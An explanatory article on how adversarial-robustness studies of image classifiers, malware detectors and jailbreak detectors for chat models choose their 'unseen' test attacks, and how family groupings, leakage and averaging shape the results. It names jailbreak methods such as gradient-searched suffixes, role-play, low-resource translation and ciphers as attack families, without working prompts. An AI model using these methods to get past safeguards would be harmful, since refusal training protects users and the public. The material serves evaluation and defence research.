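# Attack families and held-out tests: what supports a claim of robustness to unseen attacks

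## What does it mean to say that a defence works against unseen attacks?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it in image classifiers since the early 2010s. They have also studied it in malware detectors and, more recently, in language models. Most defences learn from examples of attacks, but an attacker can always try an attack that was not among them. Papers that propose a defence therefore often report that it also works on "unseen", "unforeseen" or "novel" attacks. Since nobody can test on attacks that do not exist yet, researchers keep some existing attacks out of training and test on those. To do that, they first have to decide which attacks belong together.

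### Three settings

An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel photographs by slightly shifting each pixel's colour values in whichever direction raises the classifier's error. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. An ordinary network labelled 95.09% of the unaltered images correctly. When the attacker could shift each value by up to 2 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, accuracy fell to 8.94%, and at 8 steps it fell to zero.

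Each altered photograph is an *attack instance*, a single hostile input. The procedure that produces it, at given settings, is an *attack method*. Hou and Liu used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the pixels slightly to increase the network's error and pulls them back whenever they pass the limit. The limit is part of the *threat model*, the statement of what the attacker may know and do. Here the attacker knows the network's weights and may change every pixel, but only up to the limit.

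A malware detector inspects a program file and decides whether it is malicious. An attacker can take a file that the detector recognises and insert instructions that do nothing when the program runs. The bytes change and the behaviour does not. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, lists this among the common evasion strategies, next to reordering a program's instructions or functions. An *attack family* is a group of attack methods, or of malicious programs, that a study treats as one kind. (In malware research the word usually means programs with a shared behaviour, which is not the same thing as a group of evasion methods.)

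The last setting is a chat model that its developer trained to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak prompt gets the model to answer anyway, for instance by framing the request as role-play or by adding a string of odd characters found by a search algorithm. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack instances that achieve the attacker's aim. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the complement, the share of harmful prompts that a model rejects. The undefended OpenChat-3.5 model rejected 43.22% of the harmful prompts.

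### Changing the model or guarding it

Some defences change the model itself. In adversarial training, the most common one for images, the developer attacks the classifier during training and teaches it the correct label for each altered image. AttentionSwitch makes a lighter change to a chat model, turning the output of selected internal components up or down without changing the weights. The natural measure for defences like these is the attack success rate.

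Other defences leave the model as it is and put a detector in front of it to block suspected attacks. The detector may read only the text, or it may be a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. Detectors are judged by *recall*, the share of attack instances they flag, and by the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless inputs they flag. A detector flags inputs that score above a threshold, and raising the threshold lowers both measures. The researcher therefore sets the threshold so that only 1% or 5% of a set of harmless prompts exceed it, then measures recall. The false positive rate can be much higher on harmless prompts of a different kind. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of curated instructions, the probe on the Llama-2 model flagged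 19.8% of prompts from real users.

Many papers report the *AUC*, a single number that does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input, and it can be high even when recall is poor. In the neighbouring field of network security, Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested detectors of hostile traffic. One detector reached an AUC of 0.949 on port scans, which were absent from its training data, but caught only about 10% of them at a 1% false positive rate.

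A detector may also react to an attack's form rather than its intent. A *matched harmless control* tests for this by giving the detector a harmless input with the same form as an attack, such as a role-play prompt that asks for a cake recipe. Obidov and colleagues ran a similar test with 250 harmless prompts that are worded like attacks but not constructed like them. Across five models, AttentionSwitch raised the refusal rate on these prompts from 8.64% to 13.04% with the larger of its two training sets.

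### Four readings of "unseen"

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "unforeseen attack" to image research in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) pointed out that the term still had no formal definition and that papers used it differently. Some used it for attacks stronger than those in training, others for attacks left out of training. The term has at least four meanings in use, which are easiest to tell apart when applied to a single defence.

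A hypothetical company puts a probe in front of its chat model. It trained the probe on harmless prompts and three kinds of jailbreak: human-written role-plays, requests in Zulu, and requests followed by a 20-token suffix (a token is a word or a piece of one). The suffixes come from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that uses the model's gradients to find token swaps that make a harmful answer more likely. The company says that its probe catches unseen jailbreaks.

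"Unseen" may mean *new instances of a known method*, such as new 20-token suffixes from the same algorithm. The test is a *held-out split*, which keeps part of the data out of training and uses it only for testing. Here, holding out a random tenth of the prompts would be enough, provided that no harmful request appears in both the training and test data. If one does, the probe can recognise the request and ignore the suffix. This is *leakage*, in which information about the test data reaches training and raises the score without improving generalization. Zaro's detectors flagged at least 99.9% of known attacks under a random split, but he calls such figures a ceiling because near-identical records from the same attack session fell on both sides of the split.

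Leakage can also come from how datasets are combined. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses 18 datasets of prompts, several of which contain only one class. For example, all 520 prompts in one dataset are malicious, and all 1,000 in another are harmless. A classifier can therefore do well on a random split of the pooled data by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. *Leave-one-dataset-out* testing removes that shortcut because researchers train the classifier on all datasets but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. This doesn't guarantee that the test attacks are new, since two datasets can contain the same kinds of jailbreak.

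The company may instead mean *a known method at new settings*, such as GCG with 60-token suffixes. Training must then exclude every long suffix. In Hou and Liu's results, a network trained against pixel changes of 1 step kept 86.80% accuracy at that size but 20.50% at 8 steps, under the same attack algorithm. Dai and colleagues covered this case in 2022 by defining an adversary as unforeseen when the changes it may make at test time include all those allowed in training plus others. By that definition, a new algorithm that stays within the old limits is not unforeseen.

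*A new method in a known family* would be another algorithm that finds its token strings by following gradients. The test holds out that algorithm at all its settings and leaves other methods from its family in training. The AttentionSwitch test is mostly of this kind. Obidov and colleagues trained the defence on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG, and count six other attacks as unseen. They describe five of the six as gradient-guided searches like GCG, including one that extends GCG itself. In the sixth, PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt. On OpenChat-3.5, with 30 training examples, the defended model rejected 82.13% of PAIR prompts and 90.64% to 97.45% of prompts from each of the other five attacks. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports recall of 98% to 100% on "unseen attack families" after training on two image attacks, but both of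 those are gradient methods, and so is at least one of the four test attacks.

To test the defence against *a new family*, the company would have to exclude all gradient-searched suffixes from training, whichever algorithm produced them, and use them only for testing. This is the most demanding of the four tests and probably what most readers take "unseen" to mean.

Published uses of "unseen" do not always fit one reading. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tunes an image defence against attacks that limit the largest change to any single pixel value, and counts as "unseen threats" attacks that limit the total change or its Euclidean length. These could count as either new settings or a new family. *OpenEvoShield* (2026), a defence for groups of cooperating AI agents, pools new phrasings of known triggers with attacks carried over from another task domain, and reports an average detection rate of 61.8% across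 both.

That paper describes its novel attacks as *out-of-distribution*, meaning drawn from a different distribution than the training data, but the term does not settle which reading applies. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to guess which of nine attacks or tunings had altered an image. It was right 45.1% of the time, against 11% by chance, so even two tunings of one algorithm can be different distributions. A *composite attack* combines techniques from two or more families, such as a role-play prompt in Zulu. The combination is new, although each technique in it is familiar.

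### The leave-one-family-out score

The usual test for new families is *leave-one-family-out*: train on all families but one, test on that one, and repeat for each family. For family i,

score_i = M(f trained on all families except i, tested on i)

where f is the defence and M is the measure, for example recall at a 1% false positive rate. With n families the researcher trains the defence n times, resets the threshold each time, and ends up with n scores. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) does this for a detector of prompts that try to extract a chat model's hidden instructions. Its four scores are 100%, 99.90%, 100% and 100%, and with numbers like these it hardly matters how one summarises them.

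Usually it does matter. Zaro's best detector, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), gave these scores on six families of network attack:

| Held-out family | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| Denial of service (DoS) | 98.8% |
| Distributed denial of service (DDoS) | 100.0% |
| Port scan | 48.1% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% |
| Botnet | 94.0% |
| Web attack | 58.8% |

The detector's mean catch rate across the six families is 76.2%, and its minimum is 48.1%. The mean estimates how much it would catch if the next family were a random draw from a population like these six, which suits an operator who faces many attackers with fixed habits. The minimum is more useful when an opponent can search for the detector's weak spot and use only that. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) defines the two measures as the expected error over a distribution of attacks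 and the maximum error over the set. It tested 16 defended image models against 180 attacks (9 types at 20 strengths each) and found that defences had made progress on average, but that every one of them did worse than random guessing in the worst case. Across ten image models in *Auto-ART* (2026), robustness averaged over several ways of limiting the pixel change was still 11.2 points higher than worst-case robustness.

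A weakness of the mean is that it depends on how much each family counts. For another of Zaro's detectors, the same results give a mean of 40.2% with six families weighted equally, 53.0% with only the four large ones, and 70.0% with each family weighted by its number of test records. Splitting a family into several also gives it more weight in an equally weighted mean. The twelve jailbreak families in Tehabsim and colleagues' study include three versions of one persuasion technique, generated by different programs, so that technique makes up a quarter of such a mean.

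The minimum rests on a single attack family and can be very noisy. The random forest's 48.1% on port scans is an average of five training runs, two of which caught more than 80% while the other three caught about a quarter. The minimum is also not a true worst case, because an attacker may try every attack on every input. Ibrahim and colleagues score defences against such an attacker. One of their image models kept 28.2% accuracy against the single most damaging attack they counted, but 23.5% when the attacker could pick the best attack for each image. Neither figure covers adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

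A high score on a held-out family can also come from one closely related family that stayed in training. Zaro suggests this happened with DDoS. All four of his detectors caught every DDoS attack when that family was held out, while ordinary DoS was still in the training data. But when DoS was held out and DDoS stayed in training, his two neural networks caught only about 4% of DoS attacks. A *transfer matrix*, a table of how well a defence trained on each family does on every other family, would reveal such pairs.

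### The same ten methods, grouped twice

Since relatives in training can lift a score, the grouping can decide the result. Here is an invented case. A jailbreak detector has ten attack methods to learn from, and its buyer requires at least 80% recall on every held-out family, at a 1% false positive rate. One researcher sorts the methods into five families of two:

- ciphers: Base64 encoding, letter substitution
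- translation: Zulu, Scots Gaelic
- fragments: a request cut into pieces, a request spelled out down a column
- role-play: a fictional character, a film script
- persuasion: a claim of authority, a claim of emergency

A colleague groups these attacks into only two families. Ciphers, translation and fragments hide what the user is asking for, while role-play and persuasion state the request openly and give the model a reason to comply. Suppose the detector learns only these two cues, hidden text and social pressure, and learns each one only if the training data contains an example of it.

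| Grouping | Held-out family | Related methods left in training | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five families | Ciphers | 4 | 94% |
| Five families | Translation | 4 | 91% |
| Five families | Fragments | 4 | 88% |
| Five families | Role-play | 2 | 92% |
| Five families | Persuasion | 2 | 90% |
| Two families | Hidden request | 0 | 31% |
| Two families | Social pressure | 0 | 24% |

With five families, the detector passes with a mean of 91% and a minimum of 88%, but with two it fails badly, with a mean of 27.5% and a minimum of 24%. The prompts, detector and formula are the same. Part of the drop could come from the smaller training set, because the two-family split removes four or six methods at a time and the five-family split removes only two. The colleague could check by training on equally few methods drawn from both families. If recall stayed high, the drop would be due to the lack of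 related methods in training.

Neither researcher has made a mistake. The five-family result is decent evidence that the detector will catch another way of hiding a request, such as a new cipher, but it is no evidence about jailbreaks that work without hiding the request or arguing for it. A buyer who reads only "90% on unseen attack families" can't tell whether the test used new ways of hiding a request or a different kind of jailbreak.

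## How do image-robustness studies choose their unseen attacks?

The two researchers in the jailbreak example had to make up their own attack families, but image researchers took theirs from geometry. Most papers sort attacks by the rule that limits how far each attack may change a photograph.

### Limits on the change

A CIFAR-10 photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. An attack adds a perturbation δ, another list of the same length, and the threat model caps its size at some number ε. Researchers mostly measure the size with one of three L_p norms:

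- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L1 is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs.

The perturbations within the limit, {δ : ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε}, form the L_p ball around the photograph. Balls in different norms contain very different perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) sets ε to 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. Shifting all 3,072 values by 0.03 stays within the L∞ limit but produces an L2 length of about 1.7 and an L1 length of about 92, far outside the other two balls. Raising 12 values from 0 to 1 stays within the L1 limit, but each change is 33 times the L∞ limit. L∞ attacks therefore tend to look like faint grain across the whole picture, and L1 attacks like a few bright specks.

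### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

PGD, the attack that Hou and Liu used, searches one of these balls for a damaging perturbation:

1. Start at the original photograph or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which tells how much the network's error would rise if each value rose slightly.
3. Take a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest under the chosen norm. For L∞, every value moves by the same amount α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. For L2, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. For L1, the steepest step changes only the one value with the largest gradient.
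4. If the result lies outside the ball, move it to the nearest point inside.
5. Repeat, usually tens of times.

For L∞, steps 3 and 4 come to

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ℓ), −ε, ε)

where ℓ is the loss and "clip" cuts each change back to the range from −ε to ε. Changing a single value per step makes the L1 version very slow. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, replaced it with an attack that changes a chosen share of the values at once, those with the largest gradients.

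Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. It looks for the weights θ that solve

min_θ Σ_i max_δ ℓ(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i)

where x_i is a training image, y_i its correct label, and δ ranges over the ball. In practice the developer approximates the inner maximum with PGD and runs the attack again after every update of the weights. The standard version goes back to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Nothing in the formula concerns perturbations outside the ball, and Maini and colleagues saw "no principled reason" to expect protection there.

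### Changing the norm, the algorithm or the settings

An unseen attack can use a different norm, a different search algorithm, or different settings, such as a larger ε. These changes produce very different tests. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of two similar networks trained only on L∞ PGD, one from Maini and colleagues and one from Ibrahim and colleagues.

| What changed at test time | Study | Accuracy on training attack | Accuracy on test attack |
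|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: a variant with momentum, same L∞ limit | Maini and colleagues | 50.3% | 52.7% |
| Settings: L∞ limit raised from 8/255 to 12/255, more steps | Ibrahim and colleagues | 47.3% | 28.9% |
| Norm: L1 PGD with a limit of 12 | Maini and colleagues | 50.3% | 16.5% |

The new algorithm didn't lower the network's accuracy here, but sometimes a new algorithm does. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the L∞-trained network of Maini and colleagues kept 68.8% accuracy against L2 PGD but only 18.2% against the Boundary Attack, which obeys the same L2 limit without using gradients. Tramèr and Boneh attribute this gap to gradient masking. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an L∞-trained network learns to ignore any brightness below a threshold. The L2 limit allows an attack to push a few pixels past that threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so PGD can't tell which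 pixels to change. A paper that held out the L2 norm and tested it only with PGD would therefore report robustness that the network doesn't have.

Weak settings can have the same effect. Ibrahim and colleagues' L∞-trained network kept 78.2% accuracy against L1 PGD with a limit of 10, while Maini and colleagues measured 16.5% with a limit of 12. The limits are close, but Ibrahim and colleagues took 40 steps of size 2/255 and Maini and colleagues took 100 steps of size 1. The smaller steps probably explored very little of the L1 ball. A claim of robustness to an unseen norm therefore means little without the attack's step size and number of steps.

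### Several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh asked whether one network could resist several kinds of perturbation, and proved that on a simple artificial task it cannot. Each input has one strong feature that usually matches the label, and many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with it. An L∞ attack can shift all the weak features enough to make them misleading, but can't overturn the strong one. An L1 attack can overturn the strong feature, but this uses its whole perturbation budget, so it can't also change the weak ones. A classifier is therefore vulnerable to L1 attacks if it relies on the strong feature, and to L∞ attacks if it relies on the weak ones. Any classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. If real images behave at all like this, training on one norm can make a network weaker against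 the norm that the researcher held out.

The conflict is milder in real networks. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against L∞ attacks kept 71.0% accuracy against them, and one trained against L1 attacks kept 66.2% against those. A single network, trained on whichever attack did more damage to each image, kept 61.1% when the attacker could choose between the two, compared with the 66.2% it could have reached without any conflict. Tramèr and Boneh also tested composite attacks, which apply two kinds of change to the same image, each at a fraction of its full allowed size. A network trained on both L∞ changes and small rotations and shifts kept 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind, and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

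Maini and colleagues built a better combined attack for training. At each step, it tries a move in each of the three norms and keeps the one that raises the loss most. A CIFAR-10 network trained on this attack was 47.0% accurate when the attacker could use any of the three norms, compared with 40.6% for a network trained on the average of three separate attacks. Training included all three norms, so this result provides no evidence about robustness to unseen norms.

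One small held-out test used MNIST. Training on L1 and L∞ but not L2 lowered accuracy against L2 attacks by only 2%. But L2 was probably the easiest norm to leave out. An MNIST network trained on L1 alone kept 38.5% accuracy against L2 attacks and none against L∞ attacks, and one trained on L2 alone kept 0.4% against L∞. The test also used only PGD attacks, and gradient masking is a known problem on MNIST.

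### The ImageNet-UA suite

Kang and colleagues thought norms were too narrow a basis for choosing attacks. Their suite, ImageNet-UA, reserves six attacks for testing, and they ask developers not to train on them. The first is L1. Elastic warps the image, and JPEG perturbs the frequencies in which the JPEG format stores it. Fog, Snow and Gabor overlay the image with simulated fog, snowflakes or patterned noise. All six adjust their parameters to mislead the network. This adjustment matters because random versions of the new attacks barely affected the classifiers.

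A fog attack and an L1 attack have no common unit of size, so the score for attack A compares the defence with networks that trained on A itself:

UAR(A) = 100 × [Σ_k Acc(A, ε_k)] / [Σ_k ATA(A, ε_k)], for k = 1 to 6

Acc is the defence's accuracy at size ε_k, and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training on A achieved at that size. A score of 100 means the defence does as well as adversarial training on the attack itself. Kang and colleagues use six sizes because results at a single size can be misleading. An L2-trained network seemed robust to warping when the warps were small, but larger warps showed that it wasn't. The overall score, mUAR, is the mean of the scores for the six attacks.

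They trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Four of their results:

| Training | Score on L∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|
| None against attacks | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Stronger L∞ training raised the score on L∞ but lowered it on the held-out attacks, so someone who tested only on L∞ would have picked the network that generalized worse. Training on L2 and L∞ together took twice the computation of L2 training and brought the mean score to only 50.9. Much higher scores were possible, since networks trained on the same attack they were tested on scored above 80 for every attack.

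The mean of 50.7 weights all six attacks equally, but some are much closer to the training attacks than others. L1 is another norm, and JPEG is L∞ PGD applied to frequencies instead of pixels. Fog is much further away, and it was the only attack in the suite against which L2 training did not substantially improve robustness.

### Training within a perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, took another route. They did not add more attacks to training but looked for one ball large enough to hold every change that a person would not notice. No formula for human perception exists, so they used LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network responds to two pictures:

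d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Here φ(x) is the list of the network's internal activations for picture x, rescaled so that no layer dominates. To check the distance measure, the researchers showed people pairs of original and attacked photographs and asked whether the two were the same. Across attacks and attack sizes, the average distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people saw a difference. Perceptual adversarial training is ordinary adversarial training with this distance in place of an L_p norm.

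The study tested its perceptually trained network on five attacks not used in training: L∞, L2, JPEG, a spatial warp and a recolouring attack. On 100 ImageNet classes, the network classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five attacks, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training. On CIFAR-10, the better of two perceptually trained versions scored 27.8% against four of these attacks (all but JPEG), while a network trained directly on all four scored 21.4%. Perceptual training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from the ImageNet classes from 89.1% to 72.6%.

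These numbers are impressive, but the attacks were unseen only in the sense that their algorithms were new to the network. The changes they made were mostly of a size and kind that training had covered. Laidlaw and colleagues designed their ball to contain the test attacks, and describe L_p and spatial attacks as nearly contained in it. Almost every image that was vulnerable to an L2 or spatial attack was also vulnerable to their perceptual attack. Such attacks would hardly count as unforeseen under the definition of Dai and colleagues, which compares the permitted changes. The experiment is good evidence that one broad threat model can replace many narrow ones, but it provides no evidence about visible patches, such as a sticker on a road sign, which lie outside the ball.

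The result also did not carry over easily to another set-up. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the published code on CIFAR-10 and got 3.8% accuracy against their own collection of attacks and 10.0% against L∞ PGD alone. They suggest their smaller network is the reason.

### Two definitions, two rankings

Ibrahim and colleagues borrowed a method from research on shifting data, where the aim is a model that does equally well on data from several sources. They treated each attack as a source and trained on the loss

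average loss over the training attacks + β × variance of the loss across them

with β usually set to 10. Take two networks with an average loss of 1.0 on three attacks. One has losses of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the other 1.0 on each. The variance adds about 0.27 to the total for the uneven network and nothing for the even one, so training favours the even one. The method is called REx, for risk extrapolation. The hope is that a network with no weak spot among known attacks will have fewer among new ones.

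They report two scores for unseen attacks. "Unseen by all models" uses attacks that none of the compared networks trained on. "Unseen by this model" uses everything that the particular network did not train on, so the test differs from one defence to the next. In both, the attacker wins if any attack in the set works on an image. Their CIFAR-10 results:

| Defence | Attacks in training | Unseen by all models | Unseen by this model |
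|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | L∞ PGD | 28.9% | 16.9% |
| Avg | L∞ PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| Avg+REx | same as Avg | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| MSD | L1, L2 and L∞ PGD, combined | 27.4% | 16.5% |
| MSD+REx | L1, L2 and L∞ PGD | 30.3% | 19.6% |

Avg trains on the average loss over its attacks, and MSD, from Maini and colleagues, combines its attacks step by step. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are two other gradient-based attacks.

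Plain L∞ training is one point ahead of Avg+REx on attacks unseen by all models. On attacks unseen by this model it is eleven points behind. Neither network changed. The L∞ network had never trained on Carlini-Wagner, so that attack entered its test, and the network kept only 17.4% accuracy against it. Avg+REx had trained on Carlini-Wagner, and its own test left the attack out. The eleven-point gap is therefore partly a reward for having more attacks in training. That may be just what a buyer wants, but it is not generalization to attacks that neither developer had. (Carlini-Wagner also had no fixed size limit in these tests, which makes it an unusual addition to either set.)

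Another weakness is that the score on attacks unseen by all models measures almost nothing but a known method, L∞ PGD, at a new setting. The attacks are L∞ PGD with the limit raised from 8/255 to 12/255, DeepFool with a higher limit, and two versions of AutoAttack, a standard bundle that includes variants of PGD and a gradient-free attack. Ibrahim and colleagues left out a harder Carlini-Wagner attack because it defeated nearly everything. For the L∞, Avg and MSD models, the score on the whole set equals the accuracy against the stronger PGD alone (28.9%, 16.9% and 27.4%). For the two REx models, it is within half a point of that accuracy.

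Comparing Avg with Avg+REx is cleaner, because both trained on the same attacks and are therefore tested on the same unseen ones under either definition. The REx penalty raised accuracy from 16.9% to 27.9%, which is solid evidence that it helps. For a claim about new kinds of attack, the results on two further attacks are stronger evidence than the main table, because these attacks don't use L_p limits and so come closer to a new family. Against a recolouring attack, accuracy was 63.5% for Avg+REx, 24.5% for Avg and 50.5% for L∞ training. Against a spatial warp, the figures were 31.8%, 4.0% and 12.1%.

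### The same problem without an attacker

Blur, noise and fog also make classifiers fail when there is no attacker. Researchers measure this with benchmarks such as CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 such corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images at five strengths. Developers often try to reduce these failures through augmentation, which randomly distorts the training images. To keep the test fair, researchers leave the 15 test corruptions out of the augmentations.

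Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this is not enough. They trained networks on different augmentations, none of them motion blur, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric changes such as shifts helped a lot, while colour changes did not help. The training scheme overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and a stack of slightly shifted copies looks like a blur.

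They then measured such resemblance across the whole benchmark. They described each distortion by the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a trained network. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is

d = min_a ‖f(a) − mean f(c)‖

where f(a) describes one sampled augmentation, and the mean runs over samples c of the corruption. The formula uses the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations, not the average one, because a few similar examples are enough. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels), error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

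Mintun and colleagues built 512 augmentation schemes from nine basic distortions and trained a network on each. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between error and the corruption's distance from the training distortions was above 0.6, so networks tended to make fewer errors on corruptions closer to their training distortions. Brightness was an exception. The researchers also assembled a new set of corruptions far from the standard ones. Augmentation methods designed for robustness did much worse on this set, although some still beat the baseline. Part of their success on the standard benchmark had come from training distortions that resembled the test corruptions but had different names, so excluding the test corruptions by name did not remove them.

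Some papers use corruption benchmarks as evidence about attacks. *Generalist++* (2025) tests adversarially trained networks on four of these benchmarks, counts every corruption as unseen, and refers to resistance to "OOD attacks". But no adversary chooses the corruptions to fool the model, and the two kinds of test can favour different defences. In Ibrahim and colleagues' results, L∞ training beat Avg+REx on CIFAR-10-C by 52.3% to 48.2%, but did clearly worse against recolouring and warping attacks.

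### Image studies in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still separate seen from unseen attacks in all of these ways, often using the same word for each. None of the tests below holds out each attack family in turn (leave-one-family-out).

Changing the norm remains a popular way to choose unseen attacks. *AMRM-Pure* reports 65.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against its held-out L1 attacks and 73.57% against the L2 ones. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) adds L2 results to a mainly L∞ benchmark in a section on "generalization across threat models". Its stated goal is to check that the comparison between training methods does not depend on the norm. That is useful, but it differs from claiming that an L∞-trained network withstands L2 attacks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) has the widest test of these studies, running the four AutoAttack attacks in each of the three norms and adding common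 corruptions. Since some of the four need no access to the network, gradient masking is less likely to inflate the scores.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* separates seen from unseen attacks by algorithm, training its detector on two attacks and testing it on four others. The detector had high recall on those four, but another detector in the same comparison flagged 89% to 99% of them with about the same precision (the share of flagged images that really were attacks). The four were evidently not very hard to catch after training on the other two. In a second test, the detector trained on attacks against one network and had to find attacks against another. It still flagged 93% to 97%, while the other detector's precision fell from about 90% to below 70%.

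For Hou and Liu, "unseen" refers to the attack's size limit. Their network takes the limit as an extra input, which adds 4.6% to its parameters, and trains on a range of limits. They report that it also works at limits not used in training, and they word this as a claim about attack settings.

The narrowest use of "unseen" concerns adversarial patches, which are printed or pasted patterns that mislead a classifier wherever they appear. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) uses "unseen patch detection" to mean that the patch images in the test did not occur in training. The detector was still trained on the same kind of attack, and only the pattern on the patch is new.

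## How do malware studies choose what to hold out?

Limits on the size of a change are less useful for malware than for images, because a single changed byte can break a program, while a photograph survives a small change to every pixel. Malware researchers therefore more often hold out a "family". The word has two meanings in this field, and a detector can do well on new families in one sense but fail completely on new families in the other.

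### Lineages and disguises

*MOTIF* (Joyce, Amlani and colleagues, 2021) defines a malware family as a collection of malicious files derived from common source code, such as the ransomware WannaCry. In studies of evasion, a family is a kind of alteration that hides a program from a detector. An attacker can apply the same alteration to programs from any malware family, and a new malware family may appear without any such alteration.

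*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) shows the difference between testing on new lineages and testing on altered inputs. Li and colleagues trained a Windows malware detector on files from March to May 2024 plus 500 files from one later month, and tested it on the month after that. Each month, 27% to 50% of the lineages had not appeared the month before. The detector still caught 70.3% of the unaltered malware. Li and colleagues then took malware that the detector had caught and altered the detector's input with PGD, the gradient search from image research. The detector missed every one of those files, a weakness that the test on new lineages had not revealed.

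### How researchers label lineages

An analyst may need ten hours to examine an unfamiliar malicious file in full, so most datasets take their family names from antivirus products. Antivirus companies often use different names for the same family. *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented scan report in which products label one file "Trojan.Win32.Andromeda.xyz", "Win32/Gamarue.1234" and "W32.TrojanDownloader.Wauchos.A". Andromeda, Gamarue and Wauchos are all names for one family. Another product in the report wrongly calls the file Zbot.

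Researchers usually turn such a list into one name with a program called AVClass, which works in three steps:

1. Cut each antivirus name into parts and discard those that do not name a family, such as "Trojan" and "Win32".
2. Replace known aliases with a single name.
3. Pick the name that the most products gave.

AVClass makes no attempt to judge which products are better at naming, as *AVClass2* (2020), the paper on its successor, explains.

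To find out how often such names are right, Joyce and colleagues assembled 3,095 Windows malware files from 454 families in 2021. They took the correct names from published expert analyses. The families had 968 aliases in total, including 15 for WannaCry. AVClass named the right family for 46.78% of the files. Accepting a name only if a majority of products agreed on it left 1,198 files unnamed and was right for 62.10% of the rest. No voting rule could name every file correctly, because no product gave the correct name for 18.64% of them. The collection contains a lot of malware from targeted attacks, which may be harder to name, but leaving it out raised the majority vote's accuracy only to 68.11%.

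The newer tool ClarAVy estimates which families each product tends to confuse and weights its votes accordingly. In 2025, it labelled 64.16% of the same files correctly, against 51.41% for AVClass at its default settings. Antivirus products share some mistakes because companies license each other's detection engines or copy each other's results, so ClarAVy counts products with known ties as one vote. But *AndroTruth* (2025) warns that labelling tools may still pass on mistakes shared by unrelated products.

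Switching from antivirus names to another naming scheme does not resolve how to group files into families either. *Beyond Labeling* (2019) compared AVClass names with names from YARA rules, patterns analysts write to recognise particular malware. Across 1,196 files, only three family names appeared in both. On average, the files in a YARA family had 4.2 different AVClass names. Some of those names probably refer to subfamilies, so both schemes may be reasonable and still produce different splits.

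### What a wrong label does to a split

In a family-disjoint split, no family name appears in both the training set and the test set. This keeps lineages apart only if each lineage has one name.

ClarAVy wrongly labelled 168 files as Zeus, a program that steals banking details. Of these, 133 came from variants of Zeus that have their own names, such as Citadel and Gameover Zeus. If a researcher used these labels and held out Citadel, some Citadel files could stay in the training set under the name Zeus, and the detector would then be tested on a family it had already trained on.

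Correct labels would only partly solve this. Citadel's developers built it from Zeus's source code, so it is arguably not a new family if families are defined by common source code. Joyce and colleagues gave a variant its own name when it had significant new functions and later reports used a different name for it. That rule is sensible for a catalogue, but it allows a "new" family to share most of its code with an old one.

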